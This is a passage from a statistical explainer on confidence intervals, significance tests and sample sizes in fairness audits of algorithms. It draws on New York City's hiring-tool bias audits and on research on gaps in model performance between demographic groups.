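*Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2018) proves that, as the number of applicants grows, the distribution of the estimated ratio approaches a normal distribution centered on the true ratio, and gives a formula for its variance. An auditor can then take the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors without using logarithms. In the example, this gives about 0.27 to 1.06. The two methods give nearly the same interval in large samples, so the difference here suggests that 10 selected people are too few for either to be very accurate. Both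 methods also treat the comparison group as fixed in advance, but New York's rule uses whichever group did best.

### The 2% exclusion

The department accommodates small samples mainly by letting auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. It added this option after public comments on an earlier draft. The auditor must justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio and its confidence interval themselves.

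A group's percentage of the total is a poor guide to the precision of its impact ratio, which depends on the number of people in the group. Two worked examples in the department's rule show this. In one, four of the 168 applicants are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, two of whom scored above the median. The four are 2.4% of the applicants, so an auditor would have to print their impact ratio of 0.67, for which the log method gives an interval from 0.24 to 1.85. In the other example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 0.79 is the only ratio below 0.8 in that example, and the auditor could have left it out because 17 people are less than 1% of the total.

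At the other extreme, an audit of software from the company Eightfold AI covers about 10 million job applications with known race and sex. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women submitted 11,847 of them. That is enough to estimate their impact ratio to within about 0.01 if the applications are independent, yet it is only 0.1% of the total, so the auditor could have excluded them. (It did not.)

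The exclusion also affects the same groups in nearly every audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares the threshold with census figures for New York. Native American and Pacific Islander residents each make up far less than 2% of the city, so they would drop out of any audit whose applicants resembled its population. People of two or more races make up 3.4% and would stay in the race table, but women and men in that category make up only 1.8% and 1.6%, so an auditor could drop both from the intersectional table. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for these audits, recommend abolishing the exclusion. Reporting the ratio with its confidence interval would address the concern about noise without removing the group, though for a group of four people the interval would show little except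 that the audit has almost no information about them.

### What researchers found in the published audits

The largest study is *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so they searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for about 18 months. Their dataset covers 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These reports contain 116 audits, each for a particular tool and job. They extracted the results partly with software and checked every entry against the original report.

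Gerchick and colleagues did not count how many audits included a confidence interval or significance test, or summarize the audits' sample sizes. The fields they describe for their public dataset include group sizes, selection rates and impact ratios, but no measure of sampling error. They make ten recommendations for future laws, none of which includes such a measure. They do recommend "uncertainty bounds", but these cover missing demographic data.

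Data on race or sex were missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if those applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. A larger sample would not narrow these bounds unless the share of missing data also fell.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, and all of these low ratios involved race or an intersectional group, not sex alone. This figure is hard to interpret without confidence intervals. A full audit includes up to 20 comparisons with a top group, many of them involving small groups. If a tool passes 10% of applicants from every group in the long run, a group of 100 still has about a one in five chance of an impact ratio below 0.8 when compared with a much larger group. Some of the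 low ratios must therefore be due to chance, but the 53% figure doesn't show how many.

The 116 audits also include duplicate results. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different employers, apparently because the employers had relied on the same analysis. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results measured only that function's behavior. A confidence interval would make such an audit look more rigorous but would add no information about the hiring tool.

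A smaller study from the law's first months found far fewer low ratios. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students found 18 audit reports, 13 of them unique. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors had omitted all figures for another group of people. Across all the reports, auditors used the 2% exclusion to leave out 20% of ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

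Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so Wright and colleagues could not tell whether an employer without a report was breaking the law. They suspect that employers published mainly favorable results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Confidence intervals calculated from the published audits would not correct for the missing ones.

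Stricter enforcement might bring more audits to light. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review that found the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found little wrong, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among them. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and so has a stake in enforcement. The department promised to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for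 complaints. The rules do not require confidence intervals, so better enforcement alone would not make them more common.

### Three audits in detail

The accounting firm PwC (2026) posted an audit based on 95,715 of its own application records. For each group, it reports the number of applications, the number that passed, the selection rate to two decimal places and the impact ratio, but no confidence interval or significance test. Readers can calculate an interval from the counts. Asian women passed 69.98% of the time, compared with 86.63% for White men, the group with the highest rate. The reported ratio is 0.81, and the log method gives an interval from 0.799 to 0.817. Because that interval includes 0.8, even 17,531 applications from Asian women don't quite settle whether the ratio is above 0.8. The gap of nearly 17 percentage points is almost certainly not due to chance.

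BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) for the Eightfold audit lists the auditors' criteria, one of which calls for an uncertainty analysis of the impact ratios "in the form of errors or error bars". The auditors marked the section PASS, but the published tables contain neither. Most likely, the company that ran the tests calculated the errors and showed them to BABL AI, but nobody included them in the public summary.

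BABL AI also has a criterion for significance tests, which specifies a z-test for samples of 30 or more and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones. For Eightfold, the auditors marked this criterion "N/A" because the tool produces scores. This exemption isn't statistically justified, since a scoring rate is a proportion, like a selection rate, and an auditor can test either one.

An interval calculated from BABL AI's figures would also have been too narrow. BABL AI notes that its figures count applications, not people, so the applications are not independent, because one person may have applied for dozens of jobs with the same résumé. PwC also counts applications, so the intervals calculated from its table are somewhat too narrow as well.

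The Eightfold tables also report a scoring rate over 60% for every racial group, even though no more than half of a sample can score above its median. In *Responsible AI*, its page about a newer audit from March 2026, Eightfold AI describes counting applicants "at or above" the median, which may explain the earlier figures too. Scores run from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, so many applicants must tie at the median. How the auditor classifies these ties could change the ratios by far more than sampling error does in a dataset of this size.

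Readers cannot calculate an interval for the third audit. DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), which the drug company Pfizer posted, pools data from several employers that use HireVue's assessments. DCI calculated each employer's impact ratios separately, averaged the logarithms across employers and converted the average back into a ratio. The selection rates in the table are also averages over employers, but the applicant counts are totals. DCI therefore warns readers not to apply methods designed for a single employer to the pooled figures.

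In the assessment of communication skills, Hispanic women had an average selection rate of 0.70, and White women, the comparison group, had one of 0.69. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio slightly above 1, but the reported impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.93. DCI averaged only over employers with enough applicants from a group, so the two selection rates probably come from different sets of employers.

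DCI's method is defensible, since pooling all the applicants as if they had applied to one company can create or conceal a disparity. The method also allows a confidence interval to be calculated. The formula above gives the standard error of each employer's log ratio, and the standard error of a simple average of *k* log ratios is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by *k*. DCI had the counts needed for this calculation, but readers don't have them.

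DCI also guarded against small samples in other ways. It analyzed a group at an employer only if the group made up at least 2% of applicants and had at least three people on each side of the pass mark. It also required the comparison group to have enough data across employers, even if another group had a higher selection rate. This avoids comparing every group with a small one whose high rate may be due to chance, but it departs from the city's definition and produces ratios above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found such ratios in 54% of audits, most of them DCI's. In the table for agreeableness, the comparison group is Black women, and Asian women have a ratio of 1.22. Dividing by that figure to restore the city's definition would lower the ratio for Black men from 0.94 to roughly 0.77. This is approximate because the employers behind each figure may differ.

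### Arguments for and against significance tests

Federal employment law has long used significance tests alongside the four-fifths rule. The case for using them in New York is that most groups in a small employer's audit will be tiny, and a test discourages readers from treating noise as bias. A significance test and the four-fifths rule can easily contradict each other, as the comparisons below show. The audits do not print the confidence intervals in these comparisons, which are calculated from the published figures using the log method.

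| Comparison | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Below 0.8? | Significantly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (10 of 50 against 60 of 200) | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.21 | Yes | No |
| City's example, Native American women against White men | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 | Yes | No |
| PwC, Asian women against White men | 0.81 | 0.799 to 0.817 | No | Yes |
| PwC, women against men | 0.97 | 0.965 to 0.979 | No | Yes |
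| Eightfold, women against men | 0.99 | 0.987 to 0.989 | No | Yes |

In every row, the four-fifths rule and the significance test lead to opposite conclusions. The most extreme case is the Eightfold audit in the last row, where men's and women's scoring rates differ by 0.6 percentage points. Few people would consider that gap important, but with 16 million applications it is more than 20 standard errors.

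DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, a blog post advising employers on how to choose an auditor, raises this objection. DCI warns that anyone can run significance tests on the published tables, and that the results "will routinely be statistically significant for large, aggregated samples". An employer might then have to defend itself against a finding that mainly reflects the size of a vendor's customer base. DCI's arithmetic is correct, although the firm has a commercial interest in presenting audits as risky for inexperienced firms.

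The reverse problem concerns small employers. In the invented example, the tool selects one group at two-thirds of the other's rate and still passes a significance test because few people applied. If the law treated "not significant" as a pass, a small employer could pass almost any audit, and splitting its data by job or year would make passing even easier. DCI cites a 2013 article by Jacobs, Murphy and Silva, subtitled "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad", that criticizes federal enforcement on these grounds.

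Both objections apply much less to an interval than to a verdict of "significant" or "not significant". PwC's interval for women, from 0.965 to 0.979, shows a real but small difference. The invented employer's interval, from 0.37 to 1.21, is too wide to establish either fairness or unfairness. A regulator could require the whole interval to be above an agreed minimum, which would make employers responsible for collecting enough data. Small employers would often fail such a test even with fair software, so the city would probably have to let them pool their data, with all the complications of the HireVue audit.

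### Selection rates and accuracy

New York's audits measure whom the software selects but not whether those selections are correct. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that an impact ratio requires no "true labels", meaning records of who would actually have done the job well. This makes the ratio practical in hiring, but equal ratios don't prove that the software selects accurately. Software that selected applicants at random would also have impact ratios near 1 in a large sample.

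A selection rate is also easier to estimate than a true positive rate, because it uses every applicant rather than only those suitable for the job. If a tenth of applicants were suitable, the true positive rate for a group of 500 would be based on only 50 people.

The log method works for any ratio of two proportions from separate groups. In the chest X-ray audit described earlier, the false positive rate was 1.33 times as high for women as for men. The log method gives an interval of 0.98 to 1.80 for this ratio, which narrowly includes 1, although the researchers' own bootstrap interval for the difference narrowly excluded zero. With 250 people in each group, the choice of method changed whether the gap was statistically significant.

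## Statistical theory for a single gap between two groups

Suppose an auditor tests an algorithm on 2,000 people, 1,800 from group A and 200 from group B. In each group, 10% have the condition the algorithm is meant to detect, which makes 180 positives in A and 20 in B. The algorithm detects 153 of the 180 and 14 of the 20. Its true positive rate is 0.85 for A and 0.70 for B, a gap of 15 percentage points. It classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.90.

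The accuracy of 0.90 has a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10/2,000), or 0.0067, so its 95% interval is 90% plus or minus 1.3 percentage points. The interval for the gap, computed from the same 2,000 people, is nearly 16 times as wide.

### Where the extra uncertainty comes from

The square of a standard error is the variance. The rule for combining standard errors in the first section means that the two groups' variances add:

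variance of the gap = p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B

The variances add even though the auditor subtracts the rates, because an error in B's rate is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it. For a true positive rate, n_A and n_B count only the positives. The variance is 0.85 × 0.15/180, or 0.0007, for group A and 0.70 × 0.30/20, or 0.0105, for group B. They sum to 0.0112, which gives a standard error of 0.106 and a margin of error of 1.96 × 0.106, or 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.15 therefore runs from about −0.06 to 0.36.

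Group B accounts for 94% of the variance, so more data on group A would hardly help. Testing another million people from A would reduce the margin from 20.8 points to 20.1, while testing another 200 from B, including 20 more positives, would reduce it to about 15.

The table shows how the margin grows from 1.3 points to 20.8. The middle three rows assume a rate of 0.90 in both groups.

| Quantity | People it uses | Margin of error |
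|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 2,000 | ±1.3 points |
| Gap in accuracy, if the groups were equal in size | 1,000 and 1,000 | ±2.6 points |
| Gap in accuracy between A and B | 1,800 and 200 | ±4.4 points |
| Gap in a rate that uses only positives | 180 and 20 | ±13.9 points |
| Gap in true positive rate, at the observed 0.85 and 0.70 | 180 and 20 | ±20.8 points |

The gap between two halves of a sample has twice the margin of error of a single rate estimated from the whole sample, because each half's rate uses half the data and the gap contains the errors of both rates. An auditor who asks whether a gap is larger at one hospital than at another is estimating an interaction, which is a difference between two differences. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, explains that in balanced data an interaction has twice the standard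 error of a simple difference.

Discarding the negatives causes the largest increase in the table. At 10% prevalence (the share of people with the condition), it multiplies the margin by √10, or about 3.2, and at 1% prevalence it would multiply it by 10. The margin for the false positive rate grows much less. The algorithm made 200 errors, of which 33 were missed positives and 167 were false alarms. If 150 of the false alarms were in A and 17 in B, the false positive rate is about 9% in both groups, and the margin for that gap is 4.5 points.

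Some real audits have about as few positives as group B. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 positives and 30 negatives, which would exclude group B. Even so, one of its comparisons by race uses 43 positives in one group and 31 in the other. The model in that comparison predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital, and the positives are visits by only 38 and 24 patients, so they are not fully independent. If the model caught 80% of the positives in both groups, the margin for the gap would be at least 18 points.

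### Wilson's interval and Newcombe's interval

The interval from −0.06 to 0.36 is a Wald interval, which uses the normal formula with a standard error calculated from the observed rate. If the algorithm had found all 20 positives in group B, B's standard error would be zero, even though 20 people are too few to prove that the algorithm never misses anyone.

Edwin Wilson published a better interval for a single rate in 1927. His method tries out possible true rates and keeps every rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For 14 out of 20, a true rate of 0.481 just qualifies. Its standard error is √(0.481 × 0.519/20), or 0.112, and the observed 0.70 is exactly 1.96 of these above it. The highest rate that qualifies is 0.855. Nobody has to search for these limits, because there is a formula for them, with p̂ as the observed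 rate and z as 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For group A, the formula gives 0.791 to 0.895. If the algorithm had found all 20 positives in group B, its interval would run from 0.84 to 1.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that Wilson's interval is centered on the rate an analyst would get after adding about four imaginary observations, half of them successes. This moves the interval toward one half, especially when the sample is small. In Anglin's example, software finds 88% of the texts that express a given idea. With 30 such texts, the simple interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996 and Wilson's from 0.719 to 0.955. With 300, the two nearly agree. Anglin also stresses that the sample size here is the number of texts that actually express the idea, even if the researchers labeled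 2,000 texts to find them.

An auditor still has to combine the two groups' intervals into one for the gap. Subtracting the ends of one from the ends of the other gives −0.06 to 0.41. This is too wide for the same reason that the overlap rule misses real differences, since it allows for both groups' errors to be at their worst at once. Robert Newcombe's method, published in 1998, combines the errors by squaring and adding them. The true gap is small if A's true rate is lower than it appeared and B's is higher, so the lower limit uses the bottom of A's interval and the top of B's:

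0.15 − √((0.85 − 0.791)² + (0.855 − 0.70)²) = −0.02

The upper limit uses the other two ends:

0.15 + √((0.895 − 0.85)² + (0.70 − 0.481)²) = 0.37

The interval from −0.02 to 0.37 is not symmetric around 0.15. It still includes both zero and gaps large enough to make the algorithm unusable for group B.

In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) prefer Newcombe's interval when both rates are based on more than 30 people, and find the simple interval adequate only when both are based on at least about 100. For smaller samples, such as the 20 positives in B, they prefer an exact method that few statistics programs include, and consider Newcombe's a good alternative. Another option is to add one success and one failure to each group and then use the simple formula, which here gives −0.04 to 0.37.

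For ratios, they recommend the log method only when each group has at least 75 people. The previous section applied this method to hiring audits, and one group in its invented example had 50. For smaller groups, they recommend a method by Koopman, which usually needs a computer.

Fagerland and colleagues also applied seven methods of calculating a confidence interval for a difference in proportions to a trial in which 7 of 34 children survived after one dose of a drug and 1 of 34 after a higher dose. Six of the intervals excluded zero. The seventh, from a very cautious exact method, ran from −0.07 to 0.41. In a case like this, an auditor who chose the method after seeing the intervals could choose whether to report a statistically significant gap.

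### AUROC, precision and F1

Newcombe's formula works for a rate, meaning the proportion of successes among independent people. AUROC is instead calculated from every possible pair of a positive and a negative, as *powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) describes. Group B's 20 positives and 180 negatives make 3,600 pairs, but these are far from independent, because one positive with an unusually low score affects 180 of them. If B's AUROC is 0.85, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.006, while the formula *powerROC* uses gives 0.046.

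Another common formula, DeLong's, shows why so many pairs carry so little information. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) writes it as the sum of two terms:

variance of AUROC = s₁/(number of positives) + s₂/(number of negatives)

Here s₁ measures how much the positives differ in the share of negatives they outscore, and s₂ measures how much the negatives differ in the share of positives that outscore them. The scarcer of the two classes tends to contribute most of the sum, much as the smaller group contributes most of the variance of a gap. Grolleau and colleagues mainly discuss comparing two models on the same patients, which requires a further term. When the two groups contain different people, the auditor can add the variances of their AUROCs. If both groups had an AUROC of 0.85, the margin for the gap in the running example would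 be about 0.095.

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. With the false alarms above, the algorithm flags 303 people in A and 31 in B, and its precision is about 50% in A and 45% in B. Wilson's and Newcombe's formulas work here if the auditor uses the number of flagged people in each group as the group size.

They stop working when the prevalence in the test set differs from the prevalence where the algorithm will be used. Half the people in the chest X-ray audit had pneumonia, because the researchers had chosen them that way. Precision depends on prevalence as follows:

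precision = prevalence × TPR / (prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × FPR)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Precision for women in that audit was 73%. In a clinic where 5% of women had pneumonia, the same two rates would give a precision of 13%. A confidence interval for the 13% has to account for the sampling error in both rates. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) computes a separate interval for each rate and combines the two. The rates are estimated from different people, so two 95% intervals are both correct about 90% of the time (0.95²), which leaves the interval for precision with only about 90% confidence. Alternatively, the auditor can bootstrap the positives and negatives separately and apply the formula to each new sample.

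F1 is an average of precision and the true positive rate, not a share of any set of people. Anglin uses the bootstrap for it. Another option is the delta method, which approximates a complicated formula with a straight line near the estimate and calculates the variance from that line. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives the resulting formula for F1 but advises against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

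### How many people an audit needs

The variance formula can also be used before an audit to estimate how large a gap the audit could reliably detect. Power is the probability that a study will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If detecting a gap means that the 95% interval excludes zero, 80% power requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, the half-width of the interval in standard errors, and 0.84, the additional distance needed for the estimate to exceed that half-width in 80% of samples.

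In the running example, 2.8 standard errors is 30 percentage points, so the audit can reliably detect only gaps at least that large. If the true gap were 15 points, an audit like this would detect it about 29% of the time.

Solving for the number of positives needed in each group gives

n = 2.8² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / (p_A − p_B)²

Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.85 requires n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16)/0.0025, or about 900 positives per group. At 10% prevalence, that means about 9,000 people per group, or 18,000 in all. Detecting a gap half as large would take nearly four times as many. Most audits have far less data, as did the tuberculosis datasets in Walston and colleagues' survey.

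A sample that meets a size rule for the whole population can still include too few people from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, which is about building medical models rather than auditing them, considers a model for kidney injury with a recommended minimum of 511 patients. A random sample of that size would contain about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, and only some of them would have the injury.

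Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, suggest that auditors report the smallest gap they could have detected next to each gap they measure. They calculate it from the number of positives in the smallest group. In their test on simulated patients with 16 diseases, the largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 positives, so the smallest detectable gap was 33 points. They conclude that the audit cannot show whether there was no disparity or whether it was unable to detect one.

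Their formula overstates the minimum detectable gap when the groups are unequal in size, because it assumes that the larger group has as few positives as the smaller one. In the running example, it gives 41 points instead of 30. This probably partly explains why a 9.5-point gap by disability was significant for all 16 diseases, even though the printed minimum for disability was 17 points.

For AUROC, Grolleau and colleagues recommend a sample large enough that the confidence interval extends no more than 0.05 on either side of the estimate. With an AUROC of 0.85 and 10% prevalence, their formula requires about 640 people in each group. The estimated gap between the groups would still have a margin of error of 0.07.

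### Unequal groups and tolerance margins

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor can test equally many people from both groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general formula for the total number of people:

n = 2.8² × (σ_A²/s + σ_B²/(1 − s)) / (true gap − tolerance margin)²

Here s is the share of the sample that comes from group A, and σ² is the variance that one person contributes. For a selection rate, σ² is p(1 − p). For a true positive rate, σ² is p(1 − p) divided by the group's prevalence, so at 10% prevalence it is ten times p(1 − p).

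In the earlier comparison of 0.85 with 0.80, if 90% of the population belongs to A and the auditor samples at random, the auditor needs about 55,000 people by the formula, of whom 5,500 are from B. With equal numbers from both groups, the total falls to 18,000. Singh and colleagues show that the best split is in proportion to each group's σ, which is called Neyman allocation. Here it gives B 53% of the sample and reduces the total by fewer than 100 people compared with an equal split, so an auditor who doesn't know σ in advance loses little by sampling equally.

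In the running example, testing 1,000 people from each group would likewise have cut the margin from 20.8 points to 11.4, assuming the same two rates, without increasing the total number tested. The simple interval would have run from about 0.04 to 0.26, which excludes zero. Because B would be overrepresented, the auditor would then have to weight the groups to calculate overall accuracy. Where outcomes are already on record, the auditor can also select positives deliberately, as in the X-ray study, and so reduce the 9,000 people per group to 900.

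Singh and colleagues applied the formula to a model that predicts from American census survey data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared White people with Black people, who made up 7% of the data. Detecting the observed 9-point gap in selection rates would take 855 people. Detecting the gap in true positive rates would take 1,379, even though that gap was larger, at 11 points (0.79 against 0.68). Detecting a 3-point gap in true negative rates would take 6,540. These totals assume the best split between the groups, which for the selection rate is nearly half and half. A random sample with 7% Black people would need more than 3,000 people, instead of 855, to detect the selection rate gap.

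Allowing for a tolerance margin requires more data. If the true rates are 0.85 and 0.70, an audit needs about 118 positives per group to show that the gap is above zero, and 265 to show that it is above a tolerance of 5 points.

Singh and colleagues' test assumes the model is fair unless there is evidence that it is unfair. They consider this suitable for outside auditors who want to show that a model is unfair, but suggest that a company auditing its own model might reverse the test and try to show that the gap is within the margin. The audit of Anterior's software used the reversed test. This version can require a lot of data. Even if the true rate were 0.85 in both groups, it would take about 1,070 positives in each for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls within 5 points of zero.

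All these numbers depend on guesses about the rates, which an auditor can take from training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study. Singh and colleagues describe the results as rough approximations. A pilot with 20 positives in one group would be a poor guide, because a result of 14 out of 20 leaves the true rate very uncertain.

### Small groups of students

Schools and universities use similar software to predict, for example, which students will drop out. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, point out that researchers in this field often compare very small groups. One study they cite had 831 White students and four Native American students. Another, with 18 Hispanic or Latino students among 72, described a model as "somewhat" better for them than for White students based on an AUROC of 0.81 versus 0.80.

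Choi and colleagues simulated predictions with the same error rate for every student, so any gap between groups was due to chance. In one setting, 10 of 1,000 students belonged to the smaller group, 30% of students were positives, and the model was wrong about 10% of students. The middle 90% of gaps in false positive rate ranged from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. The smaller group had only about seven negatives, so one false positive changed its false positive rate by about 14 points.

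The simulations also show the effect of scarce positives on AUROC. With a true AUROC of 0.6 and 10 students in the smaller group, the middle 90% of gaps ran from −0.56 to 0.40 when 10% of students were positives, and from −0.23 to 0.29 when 40% were. The group was the same size in both cases, but it had one positive in the first and four in the second. (Choi and colleagues ran each setting only 100 times, so these limits are approximate.)

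They then analyzed real records of 3,630 students, 2,381 of them women, using a model that predicts who will graduate. They trained it on 70% of the students and tested it on the rest. A false positive is a student who was predicted to graduate but dropped out, and who might have missed out on help because of the prediction. The false positive rate was 68% for women and 62% for men. Newcombe's interval for the gap runs from −2.8 to 15.3 percentage points.

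Women outnumbered men by nearly two to one, but the men's false positive rate was about as precise as the women's. This rate uses only dropouts, and the test set contained roughly 210 of each sex because men dropped out more often (56% against 30%). An auditor who judged precision by the total numbers of men and women would have expected the men's rate to be noticeably less precise.

For the AUROC gap of 0.032, Choi and colleagues used the bootstrap, as the theory suggests, and obtained an interval from −0.004 to 0.069. This interval is probably too narrow, because each resample contained 3,630 students, the size of the full dataset, while the test set had only about 1,090. For a test set of 1,090, the formula from Grolleau and colleagues gives an interval of roughly −0.035 to 0.10. Choi and colleagues also recommend bootstrapping when an auditor cannot collect more data on a small group.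 Resampling the same few students shows how uncertain the gap is, but it cannot reduce that uncertainty.

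## Statistical theory for many groups and the largest gap

Most audits compare more than two groups, and many report the gap between the best- and worst-performing groups. On average, the reported gap is larger than the true gap, even when the estimate for each group is unbiased.

### Why the largest gap comes out too large

Suppose an auditor tests an algorithm on six groups of 100 people, and its true accuracy is 0.90 for every group. Each estimated accuracy has a standard error of 0.03. Some groups will score above 0.90 by chance and others below it, and the auditor calculates the largest gap by subtracting the lowest score from the highest. If the six estimates are independent and normally distributed, the expected gap is 2.53 standard errors, or 7.6 percentage points, although the true gap is zero.

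Adding groups makes extreme scores more likely, which widens the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores. If every group has 100 people and a true accuracy of 0.90, the expected gap is 3.4 percentage points for two groups and 11.2 for 20. Most auditors also have a fixed test set, so using more groups makes each group smaller and its score noisier. The table shows both effects for a test set of 600 people, again with a true accuracy of 0.90 in every group.

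| Number of groups | People in each | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 2 points |
| 6 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 12 | 50 | 14 points |
| 24 | 25 | 22 points |

An auditor who reports results only by sex will therefore tend to publish a smaller gap than one who also reports them by race and age, even for the same algorithm. This may partly explain why every low impact ratio that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York involved race or an intersectional group.

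Some researchers treat a demographic parity difference (the highest selection rate minus the lowest) below 0.1 as acceptable, but sampling error alone can push the measured difference above that threshold. If an algorithm selects half of every group in the long run, the true difference is zero, yet the expected difference in an audit of six groups of 100 people is 0.127.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six ways to summarize the differences among many groups in one number. They include the largest rate minus the smallest, the largest divided by the smallest, the average distance from the mean, and the variance between groups. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into five to 150 groups, all six were too high on average. There is also a short proof of this for some of them. If the true gap between two groups is zero, an audit might find +4 points one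 time and −4 the next. These average to zero, but their absolute values average to 4, because the errors can't cancel once the signs are dropped.

The exaggeration is greatest when the algorithm performs equally well for every group. It shrinks when real gaps are large, because the same groups then rank first and last in nearly every sample.

### Subtracting the noise

Lum and colleagues chose to correct the variance between groups, because its bias has an exact formula:

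expected observed variance = true variance between groups + average squared standard error

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. For example, suppose six groups of 100 have observed accuracies of 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85. The largest gap is 9 points. The variance of the six scores is 0.0010, and the average of their squared standard errors, each p(1 − p)/100, is about 0.0009. That leaves roughly 0.0001 for real differences between the groups. The correction therefore reduces the standard deviation from about 3 points to about 1 point. If the estimated noise exceeds the observed variance, the auditor reports zero for the variance of the real differences.

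The statistician William Cochran published this estimator in 1954, and it is common in meta-analysis, where researchers want to know how much the results of different studies really differ. Lum and colleagues' contribution concerns its confidence interval. Bootstrapping the corrected variance fails badly, though it is the obvious approach.

The observed scores already contain sampling error, and resampling people from the same test set adds a second error of about the same size. In the example, the variance in an average bootstrap sample is about 0.0019. Subtracting the noise once only reduces it to 0.0010, the uncorrected figure, so the auditor has to subtract it twice. More exactly, the amount to subtract for a group of n people is 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n², averaged over the groups, with p taken from the bootstrap sample.

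Lum and colleagues tested all three versions on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. True performance was either 0.8 in every group or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance.

| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same performance, same size | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same performance, different sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
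| Different performance, same size | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different performance, different sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then audited a model that predicts from 1994 US census records whether a person earns over $50,000. The uncorrected intervals suggested that its true positive rate varied substantially by race and by age. The doubly corrected intervals included zero for both. But the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, about 15 people, so the audit could hardly have shown equal performance either.

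But one badly served group barely changes the variance. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time for 39 groups and 60% of the time for the fortieth, the standard deviation between groups is under 5 percentage points. An auditor can use the corrected variance to judge how much groups differ in general, but not whether one of them has a serious problem.

### Where the ordinary bootstrap fails

Bootstrapping also adds resampling noise to the sampling noise already in the largest gap. For six equally accurate groups of 100, the observed largest gap averages 7.6 points, and the largest gaps in the bootstrap samples average about 10.7. Neither a largest gap nor an absolute value can be negative, so the usual percentile interval almost never reaches zero. An auditor who checks whether the interval excludes zero will therefore find a disparity almost every time, even when the groups are equally accurate.

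In theory, the bootstrap requires a measure that changes smoothly with the scores. An absolute value has a corner at zero, and a maximum has one wherever two groups tie for the highest value. The bootstrap therefore fails when groups perform almost equally, which is the case auditors most need to recognize. It works normally when the gap is large and the best and worst groups are clear.

With two groups, auditors can avoid this problem by computing the interval for the signed gap first. The Newcombe interval in the previous section ran from −0.02 to 0.37, which gives an interval of 0 to 0.37 for the absolute gap.

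John Tukey's range test calculates how large the biggest gap among several groups could plausibly be by chance if the algorithm performed equally well on all of them. For the six groups of 100, the largest gap has to exceed 12.1 points to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 8.3 points for two groups chosen in advance. If an auditor picks the best and worst groups after seeing the scores and uses the 8.3-point threshold, about 37% of audits will report a significant gap even when the algorithm performs equally well on every group.

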